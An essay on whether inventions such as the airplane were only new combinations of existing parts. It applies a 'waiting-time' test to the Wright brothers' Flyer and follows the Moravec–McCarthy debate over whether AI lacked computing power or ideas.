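# Historical analogies between AI and earlier inventions: whether breakthroughs need only new combinations of existing parts

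## What the claim says and how a past invention can test it

People who forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will match humans across most intellectual work (human-level AI) often look at the history of earlier inventions, such as the airplane or the telephone. They ask whether each invention was delayed because nobody had thought of the idea or because it needed a part that nobody could yet make.

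Some people argue that the airplane and the telephone were new combinations of existing parts, and conclude that one missing idea could bring advanced AI in any year, including this one. Others argue that some of the necessary parts arrived late. *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that nobody could have built an airplane before around 1880, when engines first gave enough power for their weight. People who reason this way about AI say that the missing part has been compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Computer scientists have long disagreed about this. John McCarthy thought AI was short of ideas, while Hans Moravec thought it was short of computing power.

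In this report, a part is any device, material, method or known effect that an invention uses. A combination is an arrangement of parts that does something none of them does alone.

### Four claims that travel together

The remark that some invention was "only a new combination of existing parts" usually brings other claims along with it. Written out, the chain runs:

1. Every invention consists of existing parts.
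2. All the parts of an invention existed long before it.
3. Ideas therefore matter more than hardware.
4. A missing idea could therefore bring advanced AI at any time.

Each looks like a small step from the one above, and none of them follows from it.

The existing parts that an invention combines may themselves be recent. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, the economist W. Brian Arthur describes the Global Positioning System as a combination of satellites, computing chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. Engineers had all of these when they built it, but someone who had thought of the scheme in 1930 could not have built it. In *The structure of invention*, Arthur (2007) also counts parts that inventors can make from existing ones. This definition is generous because it allows a part to be newer than the project that uses it.

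Even if the parts of an invention were available for centuries, that does not make the idea the important thing. Marcellus' *How long do we wait for new inventions* quotes an example from the writer Brian Potter. A surgical mask is a piece of cloth over the face, and people could have made one thousands of years ago, but they had no reason to until the germ theory of disease showed them the problem it solves. In cases where the idea did come last, history can show that order, but it can't show that the idea mattered more, because a machine that needs both an idea and an engine fails without either one.

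The step to AI is the weakest because it requires that every other part of advanced AI already exists and is good enough. Nobody knows what all those parts are, since nobody has built advanced AI. "At any time" also assumes that a working system follows quickly once somebody has the idea. Arthur notes that penicillin took 13 years to go from Alexander Fleming's observation of the mold in 1928 to a usable drug.

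The slogan is compatible with both sides of the debate. A reader commenting at Understanding AI on the history of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in neural networks in 2012, offered Arthur's "combination" as the lesson, which is one camp's conclusion. But the reader supported it with the other camp's evidence, saying that the separate components took decades to come together and that only then could anyone make the final combination.

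### Invention as combination

The idea behind the slogan is more than a century old. According to Arthur, Thurston in 1889 and the economist Joseph Schumpeter in 1911 expressed it but did not build a theory of invention on it. A group of American writers including William Ogburn, Abbott Payson Usher and S. Colum Gilfillan built one in the 1920s and 1930s, in reaction to the belief that radical novelty comes from men of genius.

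Writers who speak of new combinations do not all mean the same thing. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (English edition, 1934), Schumpeter writes that to produce is "to combine materials and forces within our reach". He lists five kinds of new combination: a new good, a new method of production, a new market, a new source of supply, and a new organisation of an industry, such as a monopoly. Most of these have nothing to do with engineering, and he says that a new method need not rest on a scientific discovery. Ballandonne's *On Geniuses and Heroes* (2017) notes that Schumpeter also separated invention from innovation (putting a new thing into business practice) and thought that only innovation moved the economy. His work is therefore weak support for a claim about how inventors find machines.

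Gilfillan wrote about machines, especially ships, and saw no leaps in their history. In the words Ballandonne quotes, an invention is "an evolution, rather than a series of creations". Gilfillan held that nobody had invented the steamship and that people were still inventing it. He thought Robert Fulton, the American popularly credited with the invention, marked a turning point from slow to rapid progress. This view makes a delay hard to measure, because if people never finish inventing something, there is no date on which the delay ends.

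Usher divided invention into four steps and left room among them for a leap of insight. First, someone perceives a problem. Then the stage is set, meaning that everything essential to a solution comes within view, by luck or by trial and error. The act of insight comes third, followed by "critical revision", the work of understanding the solution and fitting it into its context. Arthur objects that this account is vague at its core because it leaves the decisive configuration to chance. The scheme still helps with the question of delay, which can occur at any of the four steps. For example, a missing part can delay the setting of the stage, and a missing idea can delay the insight.

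Others in the tradition think invention depends almost entirely on the stage technology has reached. Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas found at least six men who claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad independently, and asked, as Kevin Kelly recounts in *What Technology Wants*: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Kelly agrees. He writes that the next step seems to follow as soon as the supporting technology exists, and that if one inventor does not take it, another will. This is also a combination theory, but it implies that ideas are plentiful and that the pace of invention depends on which parts are available, which is the opposite of the missing-idea conclusion.

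Arthur's own version of the claim, which he developed into the book *The Nature of Technology* (2009), adds that every technology exploits some phenomenon, a natural effect that exists whether or not anybody has a use for it. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of the book gives the example of oil refining, which exploits the fact that the components of vaporized crude oil condense at different temperatures. Arthur separates the phenomenon from the principle, which is the idea of using it. In radar, the phenomenon is that metal objects reflect radio waves, and the principle is the idea of using those reflections to find a distant aircraft.

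An inventor can therefore start from a need or from an effect. Frank Whittle needed an engine that would work in the thin air at high altitude, and he went through rockets, turboprops and fans before he arrived at the turbojet. Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895, and within two months he was circulating pictures of the bones in his wife's hand. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) describes both mechanisms: people recombine building blocks, and every so often they capture a newly discovered phenomenon and gain a new block. They use existing technologies to capture it (radar needed radio transmitters and receivers), so combination is still involved. But the phenomenon has to be discovered first, and nobody could set out to build an X-ray machine before somebody had noticed X-rays. People cite this theory to show that an invention could have been assembled from existing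 parts, but it also explains why, in some years, it could not have been.

Heninger (2024), in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, disputes even the starting point, arguing that people sometimes add ideas that no recombination of earlier ones would reach. He names cubism, quantum mechanics and hyperbolic geometry, but his best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. A school for the deaf opened in 1977 with 40 children and had 400 by 1983. In 1986 a visiting linguist found that the pupils, who had each arrived with only a few hundred gestures, had made a language with its own grammar. Heninger reasons that a few hundred children could not have searched through all possible gestures in less than a decade.

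None of these examples is a device, so they may not refute Arthur's claim about technology. But they raise the question of how small the parts can be. Heninger concedes that a chess strategy nobody has played before is still a recombination if the units are single moves. If the units are small enough, everything is a recombination, and even a novel is a rearrangement of letters. At that scale, knowing that an invention combines existing parts doesn't help us judge how hard it was to find.

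### What "only a combination" can hide

Some arithmetic shows how hard it might be. The number of ways to choose *k* parts from *n*, ignoring order, is *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!). For a workshop with 100 parts that tries one set a day:

| Parts in each set | Possible sets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | about 14 years |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 443 years |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | about 206,000 years |

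These figures count only which parts go together, not the ways to size, order or connect them. A useful set of five could go unnoticed for a very long time even if every part were well known, which supports the view that ideas are scarce. The same arithmetic also supports the other side, because adding a single new part to the hundred makes 3,921,225 further sets of five possible, none of which anyone could have tried before.

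Inventors don't combine parts at random. Arthur says they think in "functionalities", operations they already know how to perform, and those who succeed have usually spent years collecting them. They also build on intermediate successes. Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested this with a computer program, which he describes in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*. The program began with one simple logic circuit and wired copies together at random. Whenever a result met a need on a list, such as an AND function or an adder, it became a building block for further trials. Most combinations were useless, but after about a quarter of a million steps the program had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler needs off the list, the complicated circuits never appeared. The simulation is much simpler than real invention, and Arthur and Polak chose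 the list of needs, but it is fair evidence that a combination can be out of reach without intermediate inventions, even when all the basic parts exist.

An invention also takes work after someone has the idea. Kary Mullis said of his method for copying DNA, the polymerase chain reaction, that "every step involved had been done already", and Arthur remarks that it was easy only for someone with long practice in handling DNA. The laser printer is a clearer example. "A laser plus a copier" describes it accurately but leaves out nearly everything Gary Starkweather did to make it work. The idea of painting an image onto a copier drum with a laser was already circulating, and at least one other engineer had experimented with it. Starkweather had to switch the beam on and off 50 million times a second. A laser was too heavy to swing back and forth across the page, so he kept it still and moved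 the beam with a spinning mirror of many facets. The facets had to line up to within 6 arc-seconds, at a ruinous machining cost, until he designed a lens that corrected for small errors.

### The waiting-time test

A past invention has one advantage over a future one, which is that anybody can take it apart. So list every part it needs and put beside each the year in which that part became good enough for the job. The latest year on the list belongs to the gating part, the last necessary part to become available in good enough form. Then:

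waiting time = year of the invention − year of the gating part

A short wait suggests that people lacked the part, and already had the idea or soon would have. A long wait suggests that something else was missing, which could equally have been the idea or demand. Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, adds economic feasibility, politics, and knowledge that had not spread between fields as other possibilities. A known effect counts as a part, so the discovery of a phenomenon goes on the list with its date.

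In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford gives a rough scale for judging whether an invention came late. A gap of a decade or more between an enabling technology and a product on sale should not be surprising, nor should a gap of two or three decades if the enabler is a scientific discovery. Crawford describes invention as a random process that speeds up with the pressure to solve a problem and with the number of educated, funded people free to try. The cotton gin's late arrival is therefore more puzzling than the wheeled suitcase's, since a whole industry stood to gain from the gin.

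Once the parts of an invention are listed, it is easy to calculate how long they were available before someone combined them. But someone has to decide what counts as a part and what counts as good enough. For penicillin, the same facts support three different answers. The wait was 13 years if counted from Fleming's observation in 1928, but 65 years if counted from 1876, when John Tyndall noticed the same effect. There was hardly any wait if the last part needed was a way to isolate, purify and stabilize the active substance, which Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's team at Oxford had to work out for themselves.

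Any long waiting time is also provisional, because the gating date is the latest on the list, and adding a forgotten part can only move that date later and shorten the wait. Crawford had described the first forerunner of the bicycle as wood with iron tires, both ancient, until Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly used brass ball bearings, which are much newer and may have been essential. The Roots of Progress therefore places a heavier burden of proof on anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier, since they must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle.

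Judging whether parts were "good enough" is harder still. Many parts have a performance threshold below which the invention does not work at all. Hero of Alexandria's steam-driven toy, the aeolipile, spun in the first century, but James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque, according to one analysis Crawford cites. Crawford therefore dates an invention from its first practical version. Potter asks only whether somebody could have built a working example, useful or not, which can put the same invention much earlier.

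For the electronic computer, the length of the wait depends on whether we count from the invention of the vacuum tube amplifier or from when tubes became reliable enough. Crawford is confident that the computer could not have come before the amplifier, which dates from 1907. Tubes made the ENIAC, finished in 1945, over 2,000 times faster at multiplication than the relay-based Harvard Mark I. Counting from 1907 gives a wait of 38 years, long enough to suggest a missing insight, and Crawford allows that an insight may be all that was missing. But the ENIAC had more than 17,000 tubes, and its engineers worried about failures. If tubes became reliable enough only in, say, 1935, the wait was ten years and the computer was delayed by a missing part.

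The standard becomes circular if a part counts as good enough only once the invention works, because every waiting time is then zero. We can avoid this by defining the threshold in terms of something people could have measured beforehand, such as horsepower per kilogram or tube failures per thousand hours, and looking up when parts first reached it.

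## The airplane

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville Wright flew a gasoline-powered biplane for 12 seconds. He and his brother Wilbur ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, and had flown their first experimental kite in 1899. To apply the waiting-time test to their airplane, we need to know which parts were already available, which the brothers had to make themselves, and when each became good enough.

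### What the Wrights took over

The general shape of the airplane was a century old when the Wright brothers flew. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, a technical history by a professor of mechanical engineering, credits it to George Cayley, who in 1799 sketched a machine with a curved fixed wing and with vertical and horizontal tail surfaces behind it. People had tried to imitate birds, whose wings provide both lift and thrust. Cayley separated the two, using a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust. Alphonse Pénaud, a Frenchman who died in 1880, built a small model of Cayley's design with a propeller driven by a twisted rubber band, and it flew.

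Otto Lilienthal, a German mechanical engineer, made the first systematic measurements of lift and drag (air resistance) on curved wings. He also thought that nobody could build a successful airplane without learning to fly, so he taught himself in gliders, which he balanced by swinging his body. He died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights calculated that he had spent only about five hours in the air over five years.

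The brothers took their wing structure from Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written a survey of earlier attempts at flight. Chanute braced one wing above another with the Pratt truss, a bridge design. The Wrights' *The Early History of the Airplane*, a collection of their articles and lectures, traces the idea of stacking wings further back, to Francis Wenham.

The Wrights built the engine last, with surprisingly little trouble. After the gliding season of 1902 they wrote to a number of automobile and motor builders, asking for a motor that gave 8 horsepower (hp) and weighed no more than 200 lb. Most of the companies were too busy. One offered a single-cylinder motor of 135 lb, but the brothers suspected that it would not give its rated power. They designed their own, although they had built only one gasoline motor before, to run the machinery in their shop. Their mechanic, C. E. Taylor,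 did the machine work, and the motor was running on the test block six weeks after they started the design. The finished version gave 16 hp for a few seconds and 12 hp after a minute. Orville later wrote that an engine of that size should have given more than twice as much. By the winter of 1902–03, then, a bicycle shop could build an airplane engine in a few weeks, and even a poor engine was good enough.

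### Control

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright told a society of engineers that the difficulties of flight fell into three groups: wings, power and balance. He thought people had already solved the first two "to a certain extent". As evidence he cited an 8,000 lb machine, built by the inventor Hiram Maxim, that had lifted itself off the ground in 1893 and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour. It then crashed in an accidental free flight because its operators could not balance or steer it.

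Most designers before the Wrights wanted a machine that would right itself. They set the wings in a shallow V and added a tail. This worked in calm air, but in wind the same forces that restored the balance upset it. The brothers decided to build a machine with no tendency to right itself and to give the pilot a way to balance it.

Lilienthal's method of shifting the body could not balance a large machine. A pilot's weight and range of movement are limited, while the disturbing forces grow with the area of the wings and the speed of the wind. The Wrights therefore used the wind to restore balance. When the pilot twists the wings so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle, that side lifts more, and the correcting force grows in the same proportion as the disturbance.

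Wilbur tried this "wing warping" on a five-foot kite in August 1899. He put a small movable surface in front of the wings to raise and lower the nose, and the 1900 glider used both controls. Both worked well in about two minutes of gliding that year.

Turning was harder. To turn, an airplane has to bank, so that part of the lift pulls it towards the center of the circle. In August 1901 Wilbur noticed that his glider sometimes swung the wrong way. Culick explains that the wing with more lift also has more drag, so it falls behind and pulls the nose away from the turn. In 1902 the brothers added a fixed vertical tail. It helped, but sometimes when they tried to level out, the low wing dropped further and struck the sand, an accident they called "well-digging". Orville proposed making the tail movable, and Wilbur proposed connecting it to the wing warping so that the pilot could work both with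 one action.

The pilot could now control pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up or down) and yaw (nose left or right). In September and October 1902 the brothers made nearly 1,000 glides, some against a wind of 36 miles per hour.

The Wrights developed their control system through a series of dependent steps, so it would be misleading to call it one missing idea. Wilbur found a fault in turning only because wing warping had let him attempt a turn. The brothers added a fixed tail to correct that fault, then made the rudder movable to correct a fault in the fixed tail. The rudder depended on earlier steps much as the complicated circuits in Arthur and Polak's simulation did. John Montgomery, an American glider builder, independently experimented with wing warping in the 1890s but did not publicize his work. Culick notes that Montgomery never faced the whole problem of control about three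 axes or the special difficulties of flying under power.

### Measuring wings and designing propellers

Wilbur's judgment that the wings were mostly solved was too hopeful, as his own glider had shown that summer. The brothers had sized it with the standard formula of the time:

lift = *k* × area × (wind speed)² × *c*

Here *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the pressure that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a one-square-foot flat plate facing it, and *c* is the fraction of that pressure that a particular wing gets at a particular angle. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005 lb, and Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for *c* at three degrees. The glider had 308 square feet of wing, so in a wind of 17 miles per hour it should have lifted 0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545, or about 243 lb, just enough for the machine and its pilot, who together weighed 240 lb. But that wind would not hold up even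 the machine alone, which weighed 100 lb.

Wilbur suspected four causes: his wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too high, Smeaton's coefficient was at least 20 percent too large, Lilienthal's fraction was nearly 50 percent too large, and the two wings interfered with each other. These estimates fit the shortfall. Dividing 243 lb by 1.15², by 1.2 and by 1.5 gives about 102 lb, and the interference would reduce that slightly.

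He was probably unfair to Lilienthal, though. According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, an account of the brothers' wind tunnel, the lecture left them in an awkward position because they had declared the accepted data wrong and had nothing to replace it with. That autumn they built a tunnel and tested more than 200 miniature wings. They tabulated results for nearly 50 shapes, at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2½. By Culick's account, the brothers concluded that Lilienthal's measurements were very good and that the main error was in Smeaton's coefficient.

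In the 1890s Albert Wells, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already found a better value by correctly measuring the force on a flat plate in an air-conditioning duct. The wind tunnel had existed since Wenham invented it in 1871. Ending this delay therefore required neither a new device nor a new insight. The delay illustrates one of the obstacles on Potter's list, knowledge that has not reached the people who need it.

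The brothers expected to design the propellers easily by putting their own air-pressure figures into the theory of the ship's screw, but they found that after a century of use marine engineers had only rules of thumb. So they treated each blade as a wing travelling along a spiral, which let them calculate the forces on it from their tables. This took several months to work out, because the machine moved forward, the air moved backward and the blades turned sideways, and each motion affected the others. According to Wright and Wright, their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66 percent of the power they received into useful work, about a third better than Maxim or Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had managed.

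### The flights of 1903

The brothers spent the final months on ordinary mechanical problems. Propeller shafts failed twice, and the sprockets kept working loose until the brothers glued them on with bicycle tire cement. Chanute, who was visiting, told them that engineers usually allowed for a 20 percent loss of power in the transmission. The brothers had allowed 5 percent for their chain drive, and the difference would have used up their whole reserve. They hung bags of sand from one of the chains to measure the friction and got 5 percent again.

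On 14 December Wilbur let the nose rise too far after takeoff, and the machine stalled (its wings lost lift) and came down after three and a half seconds. Three days later the brothers made four flights into a wind of more than 20 miles per hour. On the first, Orville moved through the air at over 45 feet per second but over the ground at only about 10. On the last, Wilbur flew 852 feet in 59 seconds. Soon afterwards a gust rolled the parked machine over and wrecked it.

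The machine, usually called the Flyer, barely qualified as an airplane. Culick calculates that a small error in the angle of the nose doubled in roughly half a second, which is about as fast as a person can react. The brothers had also been lucky to have a strong wind to help them take off. In 1904 they moved to a field near Dayton where the air was calmer, and a similar machine with a stronger engine often failed to take off until they built a catapult to launch it. Wilbur flew the first full circle that September. The brothers did not think they had a practical airplane until October 1905.

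### How much power flight takes

In level flight at a steady speed the lift equals the weight, and the thrust of the propellers equals the drag. The lift-to-drag ratio, *r*, measures how many pounds an airplane can hold up for each pound of drag. The thrust it needs is therefore *W*/*r*, where *W* is its weight. Power is force times speed, so at speed *v* the propellers must deliver *Wv*/*r* of useful power. They waste some of what they receive, so we also divide by their efficiency, *η* (the Greek letter eta):

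*P* = *W* × *v* / (*r* × *η*)

Culick gives the 1903 Flyer's weight as 750 lb, and Orville's figures give a speed through the air of about 45 feet per second. The drag has to be estimated from the thrust. *1903 Wright Propellers* gives a combined thrust of 120 to 130 lb at Kitty Hawk, presumably with the machine standing still. At 45 feet per second, that thrust would mean the propellers wasted only about a tenth of their power. A correspondent quoted by the University of Houston writes that wind-tunnel tests showed about 100 lb of thrust at 42 feet per second, and he estimates about 110 lb for the conditions of 17 December, with a propeller efficiency of around 73 percent. Dividing 750 lb by 100 to 110 lb gives a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7.

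The calculation then runs:

- Thrust needed: 750 / 7 ≈ 107 lb
- Useful power: 107 × 45 ≈ 4,820 foot-pounds per second, or 8.8 hp (one horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second)
- Power at the propellers: 8.8 / 0.73 ≈ 12.0 hp
- Power at the engine, allowing for the 5 percent loss in the chains: 12.0 / 0.95 ≈ 12.6 hp

The engine produced about 12 hp, close to the calculated requirement. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the thrust figure already depends on how fast this engine could turn the propellers, but it shows that the numbers are consistent. The brothers' own figure of 66 percent for propeller efficiency gives a requirement of 14 hp, so either their propellers were more efficient than they believed or the drag was lower than 107 lb.

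The table gives the engine power, in horsepower, as we change the two numbers that better ideas improve. Weight, speed and chain loss stay the same.

| Lift-to-drag ratio | Propellers 50% efficient | 66% efficient | 73% efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 16.3 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

The 50 percent column roughly matches the efficiency of Maxim's and Langley's propellers, if the Wrights' comparison is right. The brothers had a weight-to-resistance ratio of 6 in 1901, when their glider and pilot weighed 240 lb and met 40 lb of air resistance at 24 miles per hour. With that ratio and the older propellers, the Flyer would have needed 21.5 hp. Wind-tunnel data and a theory of propellers cut this by about 40 percent, to 12.6 hp, without any change to the engine.

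The saving in power meant that the engine could be heavier for each horsepower it produced. A 200 lb engine producing 21.5 hp would weigh about 9 lb per horsepower. Wilbur said in 1901 that several builders had made motors that light, but he thought an airplane would need nothing nearly as good. If the engine had to produce only 12.6 hp, 16 lb per horsepower was enough, and a bicycle shop could come close to that. In this sense, ideas and hardware could substitute for each other.

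The brothers found other savings of the same kind. They had the pilot lie flat instead of hanging upright, which exposed one square foot to the wind instead of five, and they estimated that this saved half a horsepower. In 1905 they sometimes could not bring their machine out of a turn. Wilbur worked out that a turning airplane has to support the centrifugal load as well as its own weight, and that the engine had too little spare power to do this, so the machine slowed until the inner wing lost its lift. A stronger engine would have helped, but the brothers instead learned to tilt the nose down to regain speed.

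Flying faster did not reduce the engine power an airplane needed. Langley had pointed out that a fast airplane needs less thrust, and many people took this to mean that speed was the secret of powered flight. Wilbur answered that the saving is in work per mile, while the size of an engine depends on work per minute. When his 1901 glider went from 24 to 33 miles per hour, its resistance fell from 40 to 35 lb, but the power needed (thrust times speed) rose by about a fifth.

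The exchange also has limits. At 12.6 hp for 750 lb, each horsepower held up about 60 lb of airplane. In his introduction to Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), the published text of Wilbur's lecture, Chanute said that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 lb per horsepower, and that gas engines had weighed much more. An engine that heavy could have lifted only itself, without wings or a pilot. Perfect propellers would have reduced the requirement to 9.2 hp, but the engine would still have weighed about 550 of the 750 lb, leaving too little for the wings and pilot.

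Wilbur saw that this made flight a different problem from travel by water. A boat that does 40 miles per hour with 1,000 hp will still do 4 miles per hour with a single horsepower, so builders could start with weak engines and improve them over decades. An airplane that does 50 miles per hour with 1,000 hp cannot leave the ground with less than about 500. He gave this strict performance threshold as the reason inventors had solved travel by land and water in the nineteenth century but flight only in the twentieth.

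### Whether the engine was the gating part

In a 2026 study that dates many inventions with the help of the AI model Claude, Potter names the light engine as the part that made the airplane possible. There is a good case for this. People had Cayley's layout for a hundred years without flying, and by Chanute's figures, no engine in ordinary use in 1886 could have flown even a machine as good as the Wrights'. By 1893, if Wilbur Wright's account is right, Maxim's engines could lift 8,000 lb. Potter puts the airplane's earliest plausible date, when a skilled team with some luck could first have built a working example, in the late 1880s. He puts its straightforward date, when several independent teams would probably have succeeded, between 1895 and 1903.

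Marginal Revolution's summary of the study dates a suitable engine to around 1880. This is hard to reconcile with Chanute's figures, unless somebody had by then built an experimental engine far lighter than those in general use. A date in the late 1880s or early 1890s fits them better.

But a good engine was not enough, as Langley's experience shows. He had government money and an engine that his assistant Charles Manly had developed to give about 52 hp for roughly 200 lb, more than four times the power of the Wrights' engine for about the same weight. Even the least efficient combination in the table above needs only about half of Manly's 52 hp. Langley's team launched his machine, the Aerodrome, from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, with Manly aboard, and both times it fell into the water. The Wrights flew with 12 hp nine days after the second attempt.

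Langley's failure with the Aerodrome is strong evidence that an engine alone was not enough to make an airplane, but much weaker evidence about which other part was missing. Langley blamed the launching gear, and others have blamed the weakness of the wings. The Aerodrome also lacked anything like wing warping for control, but it never flew long enough for that to matter.

The better evidence about control comes from France. Culick judges that by 1908 Louis Blériot, who flew across the English Channel the next year, was closer than anyone else to having all the practical pieces in place, except for control about three axes, which he learned from the Wrights. So five years after Kitty Hawk, France had many people trying to fly and light engines were common, but three-axis control was still missing. Potter also attributes the date of the invention to the difficulty of control, even though he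 says the engine made the invention possible. Culick is sure that somebody else would have invented the airplane early in the century without the Wrights. He may be right, but the fact that Blériot learned control from them suggests that it would have taken some years longer.

People who think ideas were the bottleneck can also point out that control needed no new material. The Wrights worked it out on unpowered gliders made of wood, cloth and wire, all of which Cayley could have obtained. On this view, the crucial method could in principle have been found a century earlier.

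Few people had a reason to work on the other problems of flight while engines were too heavy. Chanute said that engineers who examined the subject soon became convinced that the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor, and most of them stayed away. The Wright brothers called the years from 1885 to 1900 a time of "unexampled activity" in aeronautics, and engines were getting lighter in those years. The timing doesn't prove that lighter engines drew people in, and Lilienthal, who did more than anyone to start the gliding movement, used no engine for his glides. Still, a missing part can delay an invention both by keeping the machine from working and by discouraging able people from solving the other problems.

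### The waiting time

How long the airplane waited depends on what we take the gating part to be.

| Gating part | Good enough by | Wait until 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable engine, as Marginal Revolution dates it | about 1880 | about 23 years |
| Everything a skilled and lucky team would need (Potter) | late 1880s | about 15 years |
| Engines able to lift Maxim's machine | 1893 | 10 years |
| Everything several teams would need (Potter) | 1895–1903 | 0 to 8 years |
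| The Wrights' wind-tunnel tables | 1901 | 2 years |
| The movable rudder | 1902 | 1 year |

The dates also depend on what counts as the first airplane. Requiring a practical airplane adds two years to every row, while counting Pénaud's rubber-powered model would mean that the airplane came before its engine.

The rows about engines are the ones to use for this test because they measure something that existed apart from the Wrights. The last two rows cover the tables and the rudder, which the Wrights made while inventing the airplane. If we count whatever the inventors finished last as the gating part, every invention will seem to have come promptly. The engine rows give a wait of roughly 10 to 23 years, or 10 to 15 if Chanute's figures rule out 1880. Marginal Revolution calls a wait of this length "only just behind" the earliest feasible date, and it is not surprising on Crawford's scale.

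The date when engines became light enough for flight depends on which wings and propellers we assume. With those of 1901, the Flyer needed an engine of about 9 lb per horsepower, and with those of 1903 it could manage with 16. Engines presumably reached 16 first. So if we imagine an earlier team that already knew what the Wrights learned, the engine was ready sooner and the wait was longer than if we imagine a team with only the knowledge of its own day.

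## How the airplane has been used to argue about AI since 1976

Computer scientists and forecasters have drawn lessons about AI from the history of flight since at least 1976. Some say that AI has to wait for enough computing power, as flight had to wait for enough engine power. Others say that AI lacks basic science, as flight did in the Renaissance. Still others say that AI already has the equivalent of the airplane and now needs the equivalent of the rocket.

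### Enough power to fly a shingle

Hans Moravec worked on computer vision at Stanford University, where programs took minutes to do a small part of what an eye does at once. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he argued that progress in AI had been disappointing because computers were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system.

Moravec reached the figure by treating human vision as a stack of simple operations on images, such as finding edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. If the whole cortex is used as intensively as the retina, it performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research, took 160 seconds to perform one. It was therefore too slow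 by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. He then divided this by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of an image.

Hans Moravec used the airplane to argue for dealing with hardware first. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, and nature had also produced intelligence more than once, in octopuses as well as in birds and mammals. He wrote that flight without a good ratio of power to weight was "heartbreakingly difficult", but that with enough power "a shingle will fly". People could work out the aerodynamics once they had some bad airplanes to learn from. Faster computers would likewise let AI researchers run crude methods, compare them by experiment and improve the best ones. Without such computers, they had to search for efficient methods that might not exist.

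His examples don't support this very well. One was Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but Langley's full-size machine of 1903 had ample power and still fell into the river twice. The other was human-powered flight, which people were still attempting in 1976. The next year, as Shieber (1994) recounts in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, a team led by Paul MacCready won a prize when the Gossamer Condor, powered by Bryan Allen, flew a figure-eight course. Better design and materials had reduced the power needed to what a person could supply. Moravec kept the human-powered flight example in a 1978 revision.

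The Wrights also reversed the order he recommended, first studying lift and control on gliders and building a poor engine last. A weaker version of his claim is true, since more power lets a plane fly with worse wings and propellers, but more power doesn't make the plane easier to control.

Moravec wrote that natural intelligence should give us confidence that we could match it "in short order", and he thought electronics could close the million-fold gap in a decade. In the 1978 revision, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he softened "in short order" to a time span like that of other technological accomplishments, but he still thought human equivalence might come by the next decade.

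### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He disputed the premise that AI was short of power and did not discuss the airplane. He thought existing computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. With the ideas of the day, he argued, even a billion times the power might not be enough, and Moravec was asking for a thousand times less than that. If McCarthy was right, the missing part was knowledge of how to write the program.

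McCarthy's best argument used Moravec's own numbers. A slow computer can do the same calculation as a fast one, given enough time. Applying all thousand operations to one image of a million points should take 1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer machine, the KL-10, would need about nine hours. So if anyone knew a brute-force method for vision, Moravec could demonstrate it on a single picture. Moravec had written that such methods were known for most AI problems, a claim McCarthy called "simply false".

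AI has no strict performance threshold like the one gravity sets for flight. A slow computer with enough memory will eventually finish a calculation, just as the underpowered boat in Wilbur Wright's comparison still reaches its destination.

Waiting becomes impractical, though, when researchers have to run a program many times. If a program had to learn to see by processing a million pictures, at 44 hours each on a PDP-10, it would take about 5,000 years before anybody knew whether the method worked. Moravec's argument for computing power as a means of experiment therefore still holds despite the objection. McCarthy partly conceded it when he wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase". This is compatible with the rest of his reply, because what existing computers could do in principle is a separate question from how people would find the program.

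McCarthy held to his view for three decades. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for laymen, McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, but people had not known how to program them. He also wrote that most AI researchers thought fundamental new ideas were required, so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

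This implies that the date is hard to predict, but not that the idea could arrive as easily in one year as in any other. The claim about old computers is also almost impossible to refute, because it is false only if no program would work, and nobody can check every program. That nobody has written a suitable one in fifty years is only slight evidence against the claim.

### How their dispute has aged

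Moravec's decade passed without human-level machines. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, explained that AI researchers had never received the extra computing power. They went from using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper, but the money available for each machine fell just as fast, so the speed available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. It passed 100 MIPS in 1997. If this account is right, the forecast failed because researchers did not get the computers, and its failure is weak evidence about whether fast computers would have been enough.

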